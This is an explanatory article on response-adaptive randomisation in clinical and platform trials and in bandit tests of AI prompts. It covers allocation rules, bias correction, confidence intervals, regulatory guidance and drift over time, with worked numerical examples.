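The one third comes from a square-root rule. Every new arm is compared with the same control, so adding a person to the control makes every comparison more precise. If the k new arms are the same size and outcomes vary equally in all arms, the most precise split assigns √k people to the control for every person on each new arm. With four new arms the ratio is 2:1:1:1:1, which reduces the variance of each comparison by 10% relative to an equal split. *INCEPT*, the protocol of an intensive-care platform trial, gives this rule as an example of how the trial will set the control's share,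 whether the ratios for the other arms are fixed or adaptive.

In the 250-person example, suppose that after ten people on each arm, one third of the rest get the control and two thirds get the good arm. The trial then has about 79 successes and a typical error of 6.1 points in the comparison, compared with 60 successes and 8.9 points under an equal split. No real rule would identify the good arm so soon, but the example shows that a protected control leaves a lot of room to help participants without losing precision.

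Another version matches the size of the control group to that of the best-performing arm. *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses* reports that this controls false positives and gives high power with standard tests.

Viele suspects that tempering looked useful in early studies partly because it slowed the loss of controls. He usually finds that untempered probabilities work well when the control's share is fixed.

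Keeping the control group's share fixed can disadvantage the participants in it, because the trial keeps assigning people to the control even when it is clearly the worst arm. Viele proposes stopping the whole trial once the evidence is good enough, rather than shrinking the control group while the question is still open. A trial with a protected control therefore also needs a stopping rule.

### Reweight gradually or drop arms at planned looks?

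Dropping arms is a blunt form of adaptation because each arm is either kept or dropped, and the allocation ratios among the remaining arms stay the same. *Performance of different clinical trial designs to evaluate treatments during an epidemic* uses a multi-arm simulation to compare dropping arms alone with also adapting the ratios. In the scenario with the largest differences, a conventional arm-dropping design needed 349 people on average, a Bayesian one needed 201, and the Bayesian design with adaptive ratios needed 184.

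Only the last reduction, of 17 people or 8%, comes from the changing ratios. The larger fall from 349 to 201 is not a fair measure of efficiency, because the Bayesian designs limited false positives only for each separate comparison, and their overall false positive rate was almost four times as high.

Viele has become less enthusiastic about changing ratios for a similar reason. In a 2024 study by his colleagues, dropping arms performed about as well as changing ratios in the cases they examined. The version that did best dropped arms that were unlikely to be the best. Dropping arms that failed a significance test against the control worked less well for finding the best arm.

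Dropping arms is also easier to run. Fixed ratios avoid some problems with changes over time, and staff have fewer confidential numbers to protect. Reweighting has an advantage when early results are misleading, since an arm with a small share can still recover, while dropping is permanent. For most tests with a handful of arms, a sensible starting point is to drop arms at a few planned looks and add changing ratios only if simulations show a worthwhile gain. A look after every 20% of the data worked well in the settings Viele and colleagues studied.

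Neither method suits a team that needs a firm answer about every arm, because moving people to the probable winner weakens the evidence about the runners-up. Viele suggests either keeping the allocation ratios constant and dropping each arm once its own question is settled, or adapting to the probability that each arm beats the control, so that a good second-best arm keeps receiving people.

Researchers are still improving the allocation ratios. *Efficient response-adaptive randomization for multi-arm trials with prioritized composite endpoints* (Mukherjee, 2026) presents a design that allocates people using several outcomes ranked by importance, such as survival first and serious side effects second. In simulations modelled on a three-arm melanoma trial, the design assigned people to the better treatment more efficiently than designs that used one outcome, and it preserved statistical power.

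### I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP

Supporters of adaptive ratios often point to two platform trials, which are trials that keep running as treatments enter and leave. I-SPY 2 tests drugs given before breast cancer surgery, and its main outcome is whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery. A patient's chance of getting each drug depends on how well it has worked in patients whose tumours have similar biological markers. Drugs that look promising for some tumour types "graduate" to further testing, and the trial drops the rest.

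REMAP-CAP enrols people with severe pneumonia and tests several kinds of treatment at once, so a patient might be randomised separately for an antibiotic and a steroid. For COVID-19, its main outcome combined survival in hospital with the number of days free of organ support, such as a ventilator. It too adapts the allocation ratios, and it can stop a comparison or add a treatment without starting a new trial.

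Neither trial ran a second version with fixed ratios, so we can't tell from their successes what the changing ratios contributed. A drug that works could have graduated from I-SPY 2 under fixed ratios too, though perhaps later. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the trial's main feature is arguably its mechanism for graduating, dropping and adding drugs. This lets many drugs share one organisation and one control group, whether or not the ratios change.

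If a platform has no overall size limit and each arm continues until it has an answer or reaches its own maximum, giving an arm a larger share of participants mainly makes it finish sooner. Viele proposes measuring how long a platform takes to find a good treatment, and thinks researchers haven't studied this enough. The fairest test of either trial's ratios would be to simulate the same platform with fixed ratios and everything else unchanged.

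Wilson and colleagues describe SNAP, a platform trial for *Staphylococcus aureus* infections with five groups of treatments, each of which began with two arms. Its investigators will consider adaptive allocation ratios only in a group that gains a third arm.

### How trials use the method and what regulators ask for

Adaptive ratios remain rare, but trials that use them usually have several arms. Of the 65 trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 56 had a known number of arms, and 41 of those had more than two. The median was four and the maximum was 16. Over 85% of the 65 trials also used another adaptation, most often early stopping.

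That combination makes the reported benefits hard to interpret. Wilson and colleagues calculate an average saving of 22% in sample size by comparing the planned number of participants with the actual number, so any trial that stops early shows a saving, regardless of how its allocation ratios changed. One trial was counted as saving 92% because it closed after recruiting four people with a rare condition. They also report that no trial assigned more people to the arm that turned out least effective, but this check was inapplicable or unclear for 78% of the trials with results.

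Readers often can't judge for themselves because 71 per cent of the trials lacked clear details of how the statistics were implemented, and more than half of those with results did not adequately report how the allocation ratios changed.

Regulators accept adaptive designs but expect sponsors to justify them. In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared guidelines for drug regulators, endorsed a draft that FDA published in the United States as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. Under the draft, sponsors should give a "clear and compelling justification" that compares the proposed design with alternatives, including non-adaptive ones, and should generally limit the number and complexity of adaptations. The draft also warns that adapting may not be worthwhile when people enrol quickly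 compared with the time it takes to learn their outcomes.

Drug companies and European industry groups object that the demand for justification requires more of adaptive designs than of others, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. But a sponsor needs to simulate the alternatives to have much basis for choosing an adaptive design, and those simulations provide most of what the draft requires.

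E20 still appears to be a draft in early December 2026. The ICH adoptions announced in two RAPS articles, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (June) and *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* (November), concern clinical practice and drug stability. Until ICH agrees on a final version of E20, each region's existing guidance remains valid.

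### Dozens of prompts or model versions

AI products can have far more arms than a trial, because a new prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) takes almost no effort to write. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 10,000 users, with 500 users on each. If one prompt satisfies 75% of users and the other 19 satisfy 70%, the best prompt will have the highest observed satisfaction rate only about 71% of the time.

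If the team drops the 15 worst prompts after 5,000 users and splits the remaining users among the other five, the best prompt finishes in the lead about 83% of the time. The average number of test users who get the best prompt rises from 500 to about 1,100, which means 30 more satisfied users. Later users gain much more, because if a million people then use the winning prompt, the expected loss from choosing wrongly falls from about 14,000 satisfied users to about 8,500.

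Counting prompts can exaggerate the case for adapting. Twenty rewordings of the same instructions may amount to one arm tested 20 times, in which case no allocation rule can help much. The team should count how many versions could plausibly differ enough for users to notice.

It should also ask which versions need live testing. The E20 draft says that an adaptive trial should generally not replace a proper study of which doses to test. Similarly, a live bandit is a poor substitute for checking prompts on stored questions. Users shouldn't receive bad answers from a prompt that an offline test would have ruled out.

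The current version usually serves as the control, and whether to protect its share of users depends on what the team needs to decide. A team that wants to know how much each of 19 new prompts improves on the current one should give the current one about 19% of users under the square-root rule, instead of the 5% it would get from an equal split. A team that only wants the best of the 20 can treat them all alike. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* describes a scheme in which an arm that proves better than the control becomes the new control, and the remaining arms are immediately compared with it. This scheme would suit a product with a steady supply of new versions.

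If the final choice matters much more than the outcomes during the test, the team can use a rule designed for that purpose. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann proposed exploration sampling in 2021. If p is the current probability that an arm is the best one, the arm's share is proportional to

p(1 − p).

If four arms have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 of being the best, Thompson sampling assigns participants in those proportions. Exploration sampling weights each arm by p(1 − p), where p is that probability, and assigns 42%, 33%, 16% and 8%, so more people go to the arms that might still overtake the leader. The leader never gets more than half of the participants, however strong the evidence becomes. With two arms, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so participants are split equally.

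Exploration sampling can still benefit participants by moving them away from arms that perform badly, but this is a by-product. Its theory also needed a published correction. Kasy and Sautmann had claimed that the expected loss from the final choice shrinks at the best rate possible for a rule that gives the best arm half the participants. Kaito Ariu and colleagues found a counterexample and could prove the rule optimal only for a different measure of loss. Exploration sampling is still a reasonable way to choose among many prompts, but a team should compare it with simple arm dropping in simulations before relying on it.

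## Correct the bias in adaptively collected data

Adaptive allocation usually makes each arm look worse than it is. An arm that does badly early by chance gets too few participants afterwards to correct its average, while one that does well early by chance gets more participants, whose ordinary results pull its average back down.

The smallest example has one arm that succeeds half the time. A team tries it once, and tries it again only if the first try succeeds.

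| First try | Second try | Chance | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | None | 1/2 | 0 |
| Success | Failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Success | Success | 1/4 | 1 |

The recorded rate averages 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. The average is too low because half of the tests stop after a failed first try, which a second try might have balanced.

Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derive a formula for this bias. If N is the number of people who get an arm, then

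bias = −Cov(N, estimate) / E(N).

The covariance measures how much the number of people and the estimated success rate rise and fall together. In the example, E(N) is 1.5. N times the estimate is the number of successes, which averages 0.75, so the covariance is 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875. The bias is therefore −0.1875 / 1.5 = −0.125, which matches the average estimate minus the true rate, 0.375 − 0.5. Under equal allocation, the number of people on an arm doesn't depend on the results, so the covariance and the bias are both zero.

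The formula works because the totals are unbiased. Each try succeeds half the time, whatever happened before it. If a thousand teams ran this test, they would record about 750 successes in 1,500 tries, which is the correct rate of 0.5, but their separate success rates would average about 0.375. An organisation that repeats the same small test many times should therefore add up the counts instead of averaging the rates.

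Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the bias is never upward at a fixed sample size if a better record for an arm never makes the rule less likely to choose it. With three or more arms, the proof also requires that an arm's results don't affect how the rule chooses among the others. Many common bandit algorithms meet these conditions, and the proof extends to Thompson sampling.

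### The difference between two arms

Nie and colleagues also work out a test with three participants. Arms A and B get one each, and the third participant gets whichever arm is ahead, or A if they are level. If the true success rates are a and b, the biases are

A: −½ a(1 − a)b

B: −½ b(1 − b)(1 − a).

With true success rates of 35% for A and 25% for B, the recorded rates average 32.2% and 18.9%, so the estimated difference averages about 13 points instead of 10. If both arms succeed half the time, each recorded rate is 6.25 points too low on average, and the difference has no bias.

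Bowden and Trippa explain that when the same rule governs both arms, the bias in the estimated difference between them can be positive or negative, and is generally smaller than the bias in either arm because the two biases partly cancel. The cancellation can be modest, as in the three-person test, where the difference is off by 3.25 points, less than B's error of 6.1 but more than A's 2.8.

A protected control arm, whose share of patients doesn't depend on its own results, has an unbiased average, but the averages of the new arms are still too low. The trial therefore understates how much the new arms improve on the control. Bowden and Trippa found this pattern in simulations of a four-arm brain cancer trial.

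### Stopping early and picking a winner

Early stopping can create the opposite bias. Suppose the team in the smallest example reverses its rule, stopping after a success and trying again after a failure. The recorded rate then averages 0.625. The formula still holds, but the covariance is negative because the high estimates come from the shorter tests.

Stopping a failing trial biases its estimate downwards, as adaptive allocation does. Bowden and Trippa give the example of a trial that treats 13 patients and continues to 34 patients only if at least four respond. The low estimates come from the trials that stop at 13.

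Picking the best-looking arm and reporting its rate also biases that rate upward. If a team tried 20 prompts on 500 people each, and every prompt truly satisfied 70% of users, the highest observed rate would average about 74%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) says the net bias usually depends on the balance between downward bias from adaptive sampling and upward bias from stopping and choosing. Anyone correcting a reported rate has to know which of these the team did. According to Robertson and colleagues, Thall and colleagues attributed most of the bias in their simulations to continuous checks for early stopping.

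### What the bias costs people

A low estimate matters most when it leads a team to abandon a good arm. Suppose a new prompt satisfies 75% of users and the current one 70%. The team tries the new prompt on 20 people and drops it if fewer than 14 are satisfied. The team will drop the better prompt 21% of the time, and in those cases its logged satisfaction rate will average only 61%. If a million people then use the current prompt, about 50,000 fewer of them will be satisfied than with the new one. Someone who reads the log later will see no reason to try the new prompt again.

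Nie and colleagues simulated a greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the highest average so far. The bias in the best arm's average levelled off instead of disappearing, because the rule sometimes kept picking a worse arm, which it can do only while the best arm's recorded average is too low. Under a rule that favours arms with little data, the best arm's bias soon vanished, but the worse arms' averages could remain too low for a long time.

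The error can also spread to other systems. Nie and colleagues point out that the people who analyse adaptive data often didn't collect it and want it for another purpose. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the quality of prompts from their recorded success rates. The model would learn to underrate the abandoned prompts. Training on individual outcomes, pooled over many tests of the same prompt, largely avoids this for the same reason that pooled counts gave the right rate above. But most prompts appear in only one test, so developers usually can't do this. They can get cleaner data from a share of traffic with fixed random allocation, like the 5% that YouTube's engineers set aside for a partly random policy.

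### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. This calculation assumes that group sizes don't depend on the results.

This still works in large samples if each arm's share of participants settles at a fixed number between 0 and 1, as Robertson and colleagues explain. The Hu–Zhang rule described earlier aims at such a share, and in simulations standard methods have been reasonably accurate for it with 50 to 100 participants. Thompson sampling doesn't settle when the arms are equal. Pawel and Held found that its allocation probability stayed spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, however many people took part, so one trial might end up giving nearly everyone arm A while an identical trial gives nearly everyone arm B.

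A simpler rule shows how this distorts the estimates. Suppose that both arms succeed half the time and there are 400 participants. The team splits the first 200 equally and assigns the other 200 to whichever arm is ahead. The losing arm gets no more participants, so its estimated success rate stays at 47.2% on average. The leading arm's first 100 results average 52.8%, but its next 200 average 50%, which brings its estimate down to 50.9%. In this symmetrical case, a 95% interval for the losing arm still excludes the true rate about 5% of the time, but almost all of the intervals that exclude it are too low.

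Continual adaptation can also raise the overall error rate. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 100 participants, in groups of ten, with no difference between the arms and no drift. A tempered version of Thompson sampling produced false positives about 9% of the time instead of 5%, while a rule targeting the allocation ratio that minimises failures stayed just above 5%. In Pawel and Held's simulations with equal arms, the estimated difference was unbiased under every rule, but the 95% intervals were too narrow under all the adaptive rules, containing the true difference less than 95% of the time.

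### Record every allocation probability

Most corrections use each participant's probability of being assigned the arm they got. The system has to record this probability when it assigns the arm, because recalculating it later with more results would give a different number. Software that implements Thompson sampling by random draws may never calculate the probability. Its engineers can store the Beta distributions behind each assignment, or repeat the draw many times and save the share of draws in which each arm has the highest value.

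Recording the assignment probabilities takes some storage but does not reduce precision. The team must know its assignment rule to do this, and it may not if a vendor's software makes the assignments. Rawat describes a 2021 method by Bibaut and colleagues for contextual bandits that gives valid confidence intervals even when the model of outcomes is wrong. The method needs the recorded probabilities, so it does not cover cases where the assignment rule is unknown.

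### Keep the probabilities away from zero

Even perfect records can't correct the bias in the smallest example. After a failure, the probability of a second try was zero, so the log has no data on what a second try would have produced. Clipping prevents this by keeping every arm's selection probability above zero.

The lower limit caps the weight of any one person's result. With a limit of 0.1, a result can count at most ten times. With a limit of 0.01, it can count a hundred times, and a few people can dominate the estimate. In one simulated run of the brain cancer trial, the probability of getting a poor treatment had fallen almost to zero after 60 of the 140 patients. Bowden and Trippa think this is why inverse weighting did worse there than the plain average.

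Clipping gives participants less chance of getting the leading arm, and it doesn't guarantee valid standard intervals. When the arms are equally good, the allocation can still vary between the limits. Pawel and Held found that clipping and similar restraints improved the intervals, but in most settings the intervals still contained the true difference less than 95% of the time. Reducing participants' chance of getting the leading arm isn't always necessary, though. With a burn-in of 50 people, a control and two new arms, and a 20-point advantage for one of them, varying the prior probability of a tie noticeably changed the success rate while the reliability of the intervals stayed about the same.

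### Weight results by their inverse probability

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to outcomes from participants who were unlikely to be assigned to the arm they got. For each arm, the analyst divides each outcome by that participant's probability of being assigned to the arm, adds up the weighted outcomes, and divides the sum by the total number of participants, including those on other arms.

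To use this in the smallest example, the team has to change its rule. Suppose it always tries again after a success, but only with probability 0.2 after a failure. A success on a second try that follows a failure then counts as five, because the team makes that try only one time in five.

| Method | Average estimate (the truth is 0.50) | Typical error | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
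| Plain success rate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| Normalised inverse weighting | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.0 |

Inverse weighting removes the bias, but it makes the typical error almost 50% larger, and one test in twenty gives an estimated success rate of 250%. The normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of opportunities. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but some bias remains.

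Normalised weighting did better in Bowden and Trippa's simulations of 25 patients under randomised play-the-winner. Its bias was negligible in four of the six settings, and its typical error was about the same as the plain average's. But in the brain cancer trial, normalised weighting generally had a larger error than the plain average.

In the brain cancer trial, Rao–Blackwellisation removed the bias and had a smaller typical error than either the plain average or normalised weighting, but it takes far more computing. It averages the inverse-weighted estimates over all the orders in which patients could have arrived and produced the same final totals, giving more weight to orders that the allocation rule was more likely to produce.

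*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, a methodological review, warns that removing all bias can make an estimate so imprecise that it has little practical use. Reducing the bias is sometimes better than eliminating it. Before choosing a method, a team should compare each one's total error under the team's own design, as in the table.

### Use adaptive weights or analyse each batch

Rawat describes a compromise that Hadad and colleagues published in 2021. It first predicts each outcome and applies inverse weighting only to the prediction errors, which reduces variance if the predictions are good. It then multiplies each observation's weight by a factor roughly proportional to the square root of its allocation probability.

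For example, if two observations have allocation probabilities of 0.04 and 0.64, their ordinary inverse weights are 25 and about 1.6, so the less likely one counts 16 times as much. Multiplying each weight by the square root of its probability gives 5 and 1.25, so the less likely one counts only 4 times as much.

This stabilises the variance enough for an ordinary confidence interval to work in large samples. The probabilities must stay above zero. As data accumulate, either the probabilities must settle or the model that predicts the outcomes must become accurate. Hadad and colleagues don't claim that their weights minimise the variance. In the newer comparison described below, their intervals were about as reliable as those from simulation but usually wider.

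A team that updates its allocation only between batches can use a simpler method. The probabilities are fixed within a batch, so each batch is an ordinary randomised experiment. The analyst can divide the difference between the arms in each batch by its standard error, add up the results and divide the sum by the square root of the number of batches. If every batch has enough people on both arms, the final figure behaves like an ordinary test statistic when the arms are equal, even if the allocation never settles.

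This method loses some information because it counts lopsided batches as much as balanced ones. Suppose one batch of 100 people is split 50:50 between two arms and the next is split 90:10. If outcomes vary equally on both arms, the method keeps 94% of the information that the best weighting of the two batches would give. The loss grows if many batches are very uneven.

### Run the allocation rule again

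A randomisation test estimates how often the allocation rule would have produced such a large difference if the arms had no effect. The analyst keeps every participant's outcome fixed, reruns the rule many times and recalculates the difference each time. Robertson and colleagues cite work showing that 15,000 reruns are enough to estimate even very small probabilities accurately.

The Michigan ECMO trial is small enough to calculate by hand. If the treatment made no difference, the second baby would have died either way and the others would have survived. Chance decided the treatment of only the first ten babies, because random assignment ended there and the last two got ECMO automatically. The urn rule would have put only the second baby on conventional treatment with probability

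1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 1/22,

or about 4.5%, which is only weak evidence against chance.

A randomisation test requires the exact allocation rule, but not a large sample or a settled allocation. It can have less power than a standard test, though, particularly when the allocation probabilities vary a lot. It also tests only whether there is any effect, so estimating its size takes further work.

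In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) build confidence intervals from simulated reruns of the experiment. They assume a success rate for one arm, estimate the rates of the others and simulate the whole experiment many times under the original allocation rule. If the arm's observed average would be unusual in those simulations, they reject the assumed rate. The interval contains all the rates they don't reject.

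Using the other arms' observed averages in the simulation isn't safe. It produced error rates up to 12 percentage points above the target in a design that tests two arms equally and then assigns everyone else to the leader. Cho and colleagues correct this by assuming the other arms are somewhat better than they looked. The simulated rule then tends to give the arm under study fewer people, which spreads out its simulated averages and makes a possible rate harder to reject. With 100 people on another arm, their formula raises that arm's estimated rate by 15 percentage points, though the adjustment shrinks as the sample grows.

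The method helps most with the arms to which adaptive allocation assigns the fewest people. In their tests with three arms and 200 to 1,600 participants, the intervals for the worst arm were up to 50% narrower than those from the next best method. They also reanalysed a survey experiment by Offer-Westort and colleagues, in which Thompson sampling assigned 1,000 people to different wordings of a ballot measure. For the three least popular wordings, the new intervals were up to about half as wide as the published ones. For the most popular wordings, they were slightly wider than those from the best alternative method.

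The gain depends on knowing the allocation rule. Some methods remain valid under any rule, but their intervals are often much wider because they have to allow for rules the team didn't use. Cho and colleagues prove that their method controls errors in large samples for three kinds of design, which don't include unrestricted Thompson sampling. Their proof for clipped rules assumes a single best arm, so a team that expects a tie for best should check the error rate by simulation.

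Praharaj and colleagues use simulation to estimate how well the bandit itself would do on average if someone ran it again. They fit a model of each arm's outcomes, run the bandit in that model many times and account for uncertainty about the model in the interval. This method avoids inverse weights and works with Thompson sampling, but every arm still needs enough exploration for the model to be reliable. In tests, including a simulation based on a Ugandan trial of payments for answering phone surveys, their intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. Standard methods often produced intervals that were too narrow.

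### When the plain average is good enough

Many teams won't need these methods. The formula divides by the expected number of people on the arm, so the bias is usually small when every arm has plenty of participants. In the 400-person example, the average bias for each arm was 0.9 percentage points, while the typical random error was 5 points with 100 people and 2.9 with 300. Bowden and Trippa describe the bias as small in the designs they studied. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the averages still approach the true values when a team samples adaptively, stops early and chooses a winner.

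An arm's average can approach the true value while its standard confidence interval remains unreliable, as happens under Thompson sampling when the arms are equally good. A large study doesn't help much either if only 20 participants received the arm in question.

Bayesian analysts go further and deny that adaptive allocation creates any special difficulty. The chance of giving the next person arm A depends on earlier results. Because the analyst already knows those results, this chance adds no information about A's true success rate and cancels out of the Bayesian calculation. A failure also counts the same whether or not the team had planned to stop after it.

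In the smallest example, a uniform prior gives estimates of 1/3 after one failure, 1/2 after a success and a failure, and 3/4 after two successes. For an arm with a true rate of 0.5, these estimates average 0.479, much closer than the plain average's 0.375. If the team tested many arms with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the prior assumes, the biases would average zero.

Whether that is enough depends on the guarantee someone needs. A team choosing among many similar prompts may care about being right on average across them. A regulator judging one drug wants to know how often the trial would lead to approval if the drug didn't work, and a Bayesian calculation that ignores the allocation rule doesn't give that rate. The Bayesian argument also holds only if the analysis includes everything that influenced both the allocation and the outcomes. If a contextual bandit gives one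 arm mostly to experienced users and the log omits their experience, neither a Bayesian estimate nor a plain average can separate the effect of the arm from the effect of experience.

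## Guard against changes over time

Suppose two arms are identical. In the first period, both succeed with 30% of people, and 50 people get each arm. In the second period, both succeed with 50%, perhaps because healthier patients are enrolling. By then, a run of luck has led an adaptive rule to assign 80 people to arm A and 20 to arm B. On average, the results look like this.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
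|---|---|---|
| First period | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Second period | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Both periods pooled | 55 of 130 (42.3%) | 25 of 70 (35.7%) |

Within each period the arms are equal, but pooling the periods puts A ahead by 6.6 points. About 62% of A's participants arrived in the better period, compared with 29% of B's. The false gap is the difference between those shares, multiplied by the change in the success rate:

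(80/130 − 20/70) × 20 points = 6.6 points.

With these group sizes, a standard test at the 5% level would find a difference between the arms about 14% of the time. Drift causes this error only when the allocation also changes. A constant 80:20 split would give both arms the same mix of early and late participants, so the gap would disappear.

An adaptive rule can then reinforce its own error. Thompson sampling with the pooled results would assign the next participant to arm A with a probability of about 0.81. If both arms' success rates rose again, to 70%, and 80 of the next 100 people were assigned to A, the pooled gap would grow to 9.5 points and the probability of assigning the next participant to A would exceed 0.9.

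Participants lose nothing from this when the arms are identical, but it can also happen when the neglected arm is better. If B's success rate were five points higher than A's in both periods, A would still have the higher pooled success rate, 42.3% to 40.7%.

Falling success rates have the opposite effect. If both arms had dropped to 10% in the second period, the pooled rates would be 17.7% for A and 24.3% for B, and the rule would start moving people to B. So when outcomes are getting worse, the rule tends to move people away from whichever arm it has recently favoured, even if that arm is actually better.

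### How much drift does it take?

Sofía Villar, Jack Bowden and James Wason measured the effect in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*. They simulated trials of 100 people, in groups of ten, with two identical arms that started at a 30% success rate. They raised both rates steadily over the trial, by up to 24 percentage points.

Robertson and colleagues summarise how drift affects type I error rates. For Thompson sampling with a rising c, the rate rose from about 9% without drift to almost 15% with the strongest drift. For a more aggressive rule, which takes future participants into account and comes close to maximising successes, it rose from 5% to almost 25%. The rate stayed just above 5% for the failure-minimising rule described earlier, and did not change with drift for equal allocation.

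Villar and colleagues also simulated trials in which the mix of patients changed over time. Each trial had 200 people in ten groups. Some patients had a 60% chance of success and others 30%, whichever arm they got. The share with the 60% chance rose from half at the start to as much as 95% by the end.

| Rise in the overall success rate | Equal allocation | Failure-minimising | Tempered Thompson | Forward-planning |
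|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 2.7 points | 5.3% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| 6.8 points | 5.4% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| 13.5 points | 5.3% | 5.6% | 12.2% | 14.7% |

They conclude that a trend does serious damage only if it changes the success rate by more than about a quarter, and that critics should not treat all adaptive rules alike. Both points are fair, but a quarter of a 30% success rate is less than eight percentage points, and a trial that lasts several years could drift that far if the standard of care improves or new hospitals join. The rule that resisted drift best also moves the fewest people to the better arm, so a team that adapts strongly enough to help its participants much will need to correct for drift.

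### Long trials and epidemics

Proschan and Evans (2020), in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, argue that drift is most likely in the very trials for which people recommend adaptive allocation. Platform trials can run for years. In an epidemic, the virus changes, resistance develops, seasons pass, doctors learn how to treat the disease, and a vaccine may make the remaining cases milder. Proschan and Evans advise against adaptive allocation in both platform trials and epidemics. Yarnell, Fowler and colleagues (2022) later used simulations to reach the conclusion in the title of their paper, *COVID-19 pandemic surges can induce bias in trials using response adaptive randomization*.

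*Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (Chandereng and Chappell, 2019) lists less obvious causes of drift, including new diagnostic methods that change who counts as having the disease and recruiters who informally relax the entry criteria. In the BATTLE lung cancer trial, more smokers enrolled towards the end. An investigator who favoured one treatment could even create drift on purpose, by waiting until that treatment was ahead and then enrolling healthier patients, most of whom would get it.

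Proschan and Evans also point to I-SPY 2, where 57% of the patients on the drug neratinib had HER2-positive tumours, compared with 28% of the controls. Ordinary randomisation very rarely produces an imbalance that large. I-SPY 2 deliberately adapts to tumour type, so the imbalance is weak evidence about drift, but it does show that a pooled comparison of the two groups would be misleading.

Defenders of adaptive allocation mostly accept that changes over time are a problem, but say designers can handle it. Berry Consultants (2025), Viele's firm, recommend modelling time trends correctly and enrolling controls throughout the trial. Korn and Freidlin returned to the question in 2022 and argued that the corrections remove the bias but make the trial less efficient. Both sides agree that an uncorrected analysis is unsafe, but they still disagree about how much efficiency is lost with each correction.

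### Compare people who took part at the same time

The simplest correction is to adapt in batches and compare the arms within each one, as described earlier. Trial statisticians call the batches blocks. Drift during a block causes no bias, because its allocation probability stays the same. The analyst then averages the differences from all the blocks, weighting each by

1 / (1/N_A + 1/N_B),

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of people on each arm in that block.

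In the two-period example, the first block gets a weight of 25 and the second a weight of 16. The difference is zero in both blocks, so the weighted average is also zero. The total weight is 41, compared with 50 if both blocks had been split evenly, so the 200 people provide as much information as 164 people split evenly.

Equal group sizes overall don't guarantee a precise comparison within blocks. Proschan and Evans imagine a trial of 20 people that assigns treatment and control 9:1 in the first half and 1:9 in the second. Both groups end up with ten people, but the only comparison that is safe from drift, the one within each half, has 2.8 times the variance it would have with an equal split.

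Blocks also have to be large enough to include people on both arms. If each block has two people and a coin toss assigns each person, half the blocks will have both people on the same arm and provide no information about the difference between the arms. Chandereng and Chappell simulated 200-person trials without drift, using the failure-minimising rule and success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Number of blocks | Power | Average surplus on the better arm |
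|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 9 people |
| 4 | 46% | 13 people |
| 10 | 44% | 15 people |
| 20 | 43% | 16 people |
| 100 | 20% | 16 people |

Four blocks give participants most of the benefit of continual adaptation. Going from 20 blocks to 100 cuts power by more than half and adds almost no benefit. This rule is mild, however, and a stronger one would sacrifice more for the same protection.

A correction in the final analysis doesn't help participants if the allocation rule still uses pooled results. The rule would keep assigning people to the option that falsely appears best, and the analyst would find out only at the end. The allocation rule therefore also needs to use estimates from comparisons within blocks.

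A version of this problem arises in platform trials whenever a new arm joins. Suppose the control succeeds with 30% of people in the first year and 50% in the second, with 100 people on it each year, and a new arm identical to the control joins in the second year. The new arm's success rate is 50% and the full control group's is 40%, so the new arm looks ten points better. The difference disappears when the new arm is compared only with concurrent controls, the people assigned to the control while the new arm was also open, because their success rate is also 50%. However, this comparison leaves out half of the control group.

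Even with concurrent controls, changes in success rates over time can bias the comparison if the new arm's share also changes while it is open. Suppose the control gets 33 people in each of two periods, the new arm gets 20 and then 50, and both arms' success rates rise from 30% to 50%. The new arm then appears 4.3 percentage points better overall. In simulations by Villar and colleagues, protecting the control's share was enough to keep false positives at or below about 5%, but comparing the arms within blocks is a simple extra precaution.

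### Rerun the allocation or model the trend

A randomisation test, which reruns the allocation rule on the recorded outcomes, also protects against drift. The outcomes stay in their original order, so every rerun contains the same trend as the real experiment. Simon and Simon proved in 2011 that the test controls false positives in a two-arm trial under any trend, even if its shape is unknown.

Villar and colleagues tried the randomisation test with the forward-planning rule, and false positives stayed between 4.4% and 4.8% even with the strongest drift. To measure the loss of power, they simulated trials of 150 people with success rates of 30% and 70%. Without drift, the rule had 81% power with a standard test and 61% with the randomisation test, while equal allocation had 99%. But the rule gave 87% of participants the better arm, which produced 22 more successes than an equal split.

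When the success rates drifted upwards by 24 points, the standard test's power appeared to rise to 98%, but only because the trend exaggerated the difference between the arms. Most people on the better arm arrived late, when outcomes were better for everyone.

Another option is to add time to the statistical model, which then estimates how outcomes change over the trial and how much the arms differ after adjusting for that change. With a 16-point trend of the shape the model assumed, this gave the forward-planning rule about 74% power, more than the randomisation test did. In a separate simulation of identical arms, false positives stayed near 5%, but only with a correction for cases where a rarely used arm had a few participants and no successes.

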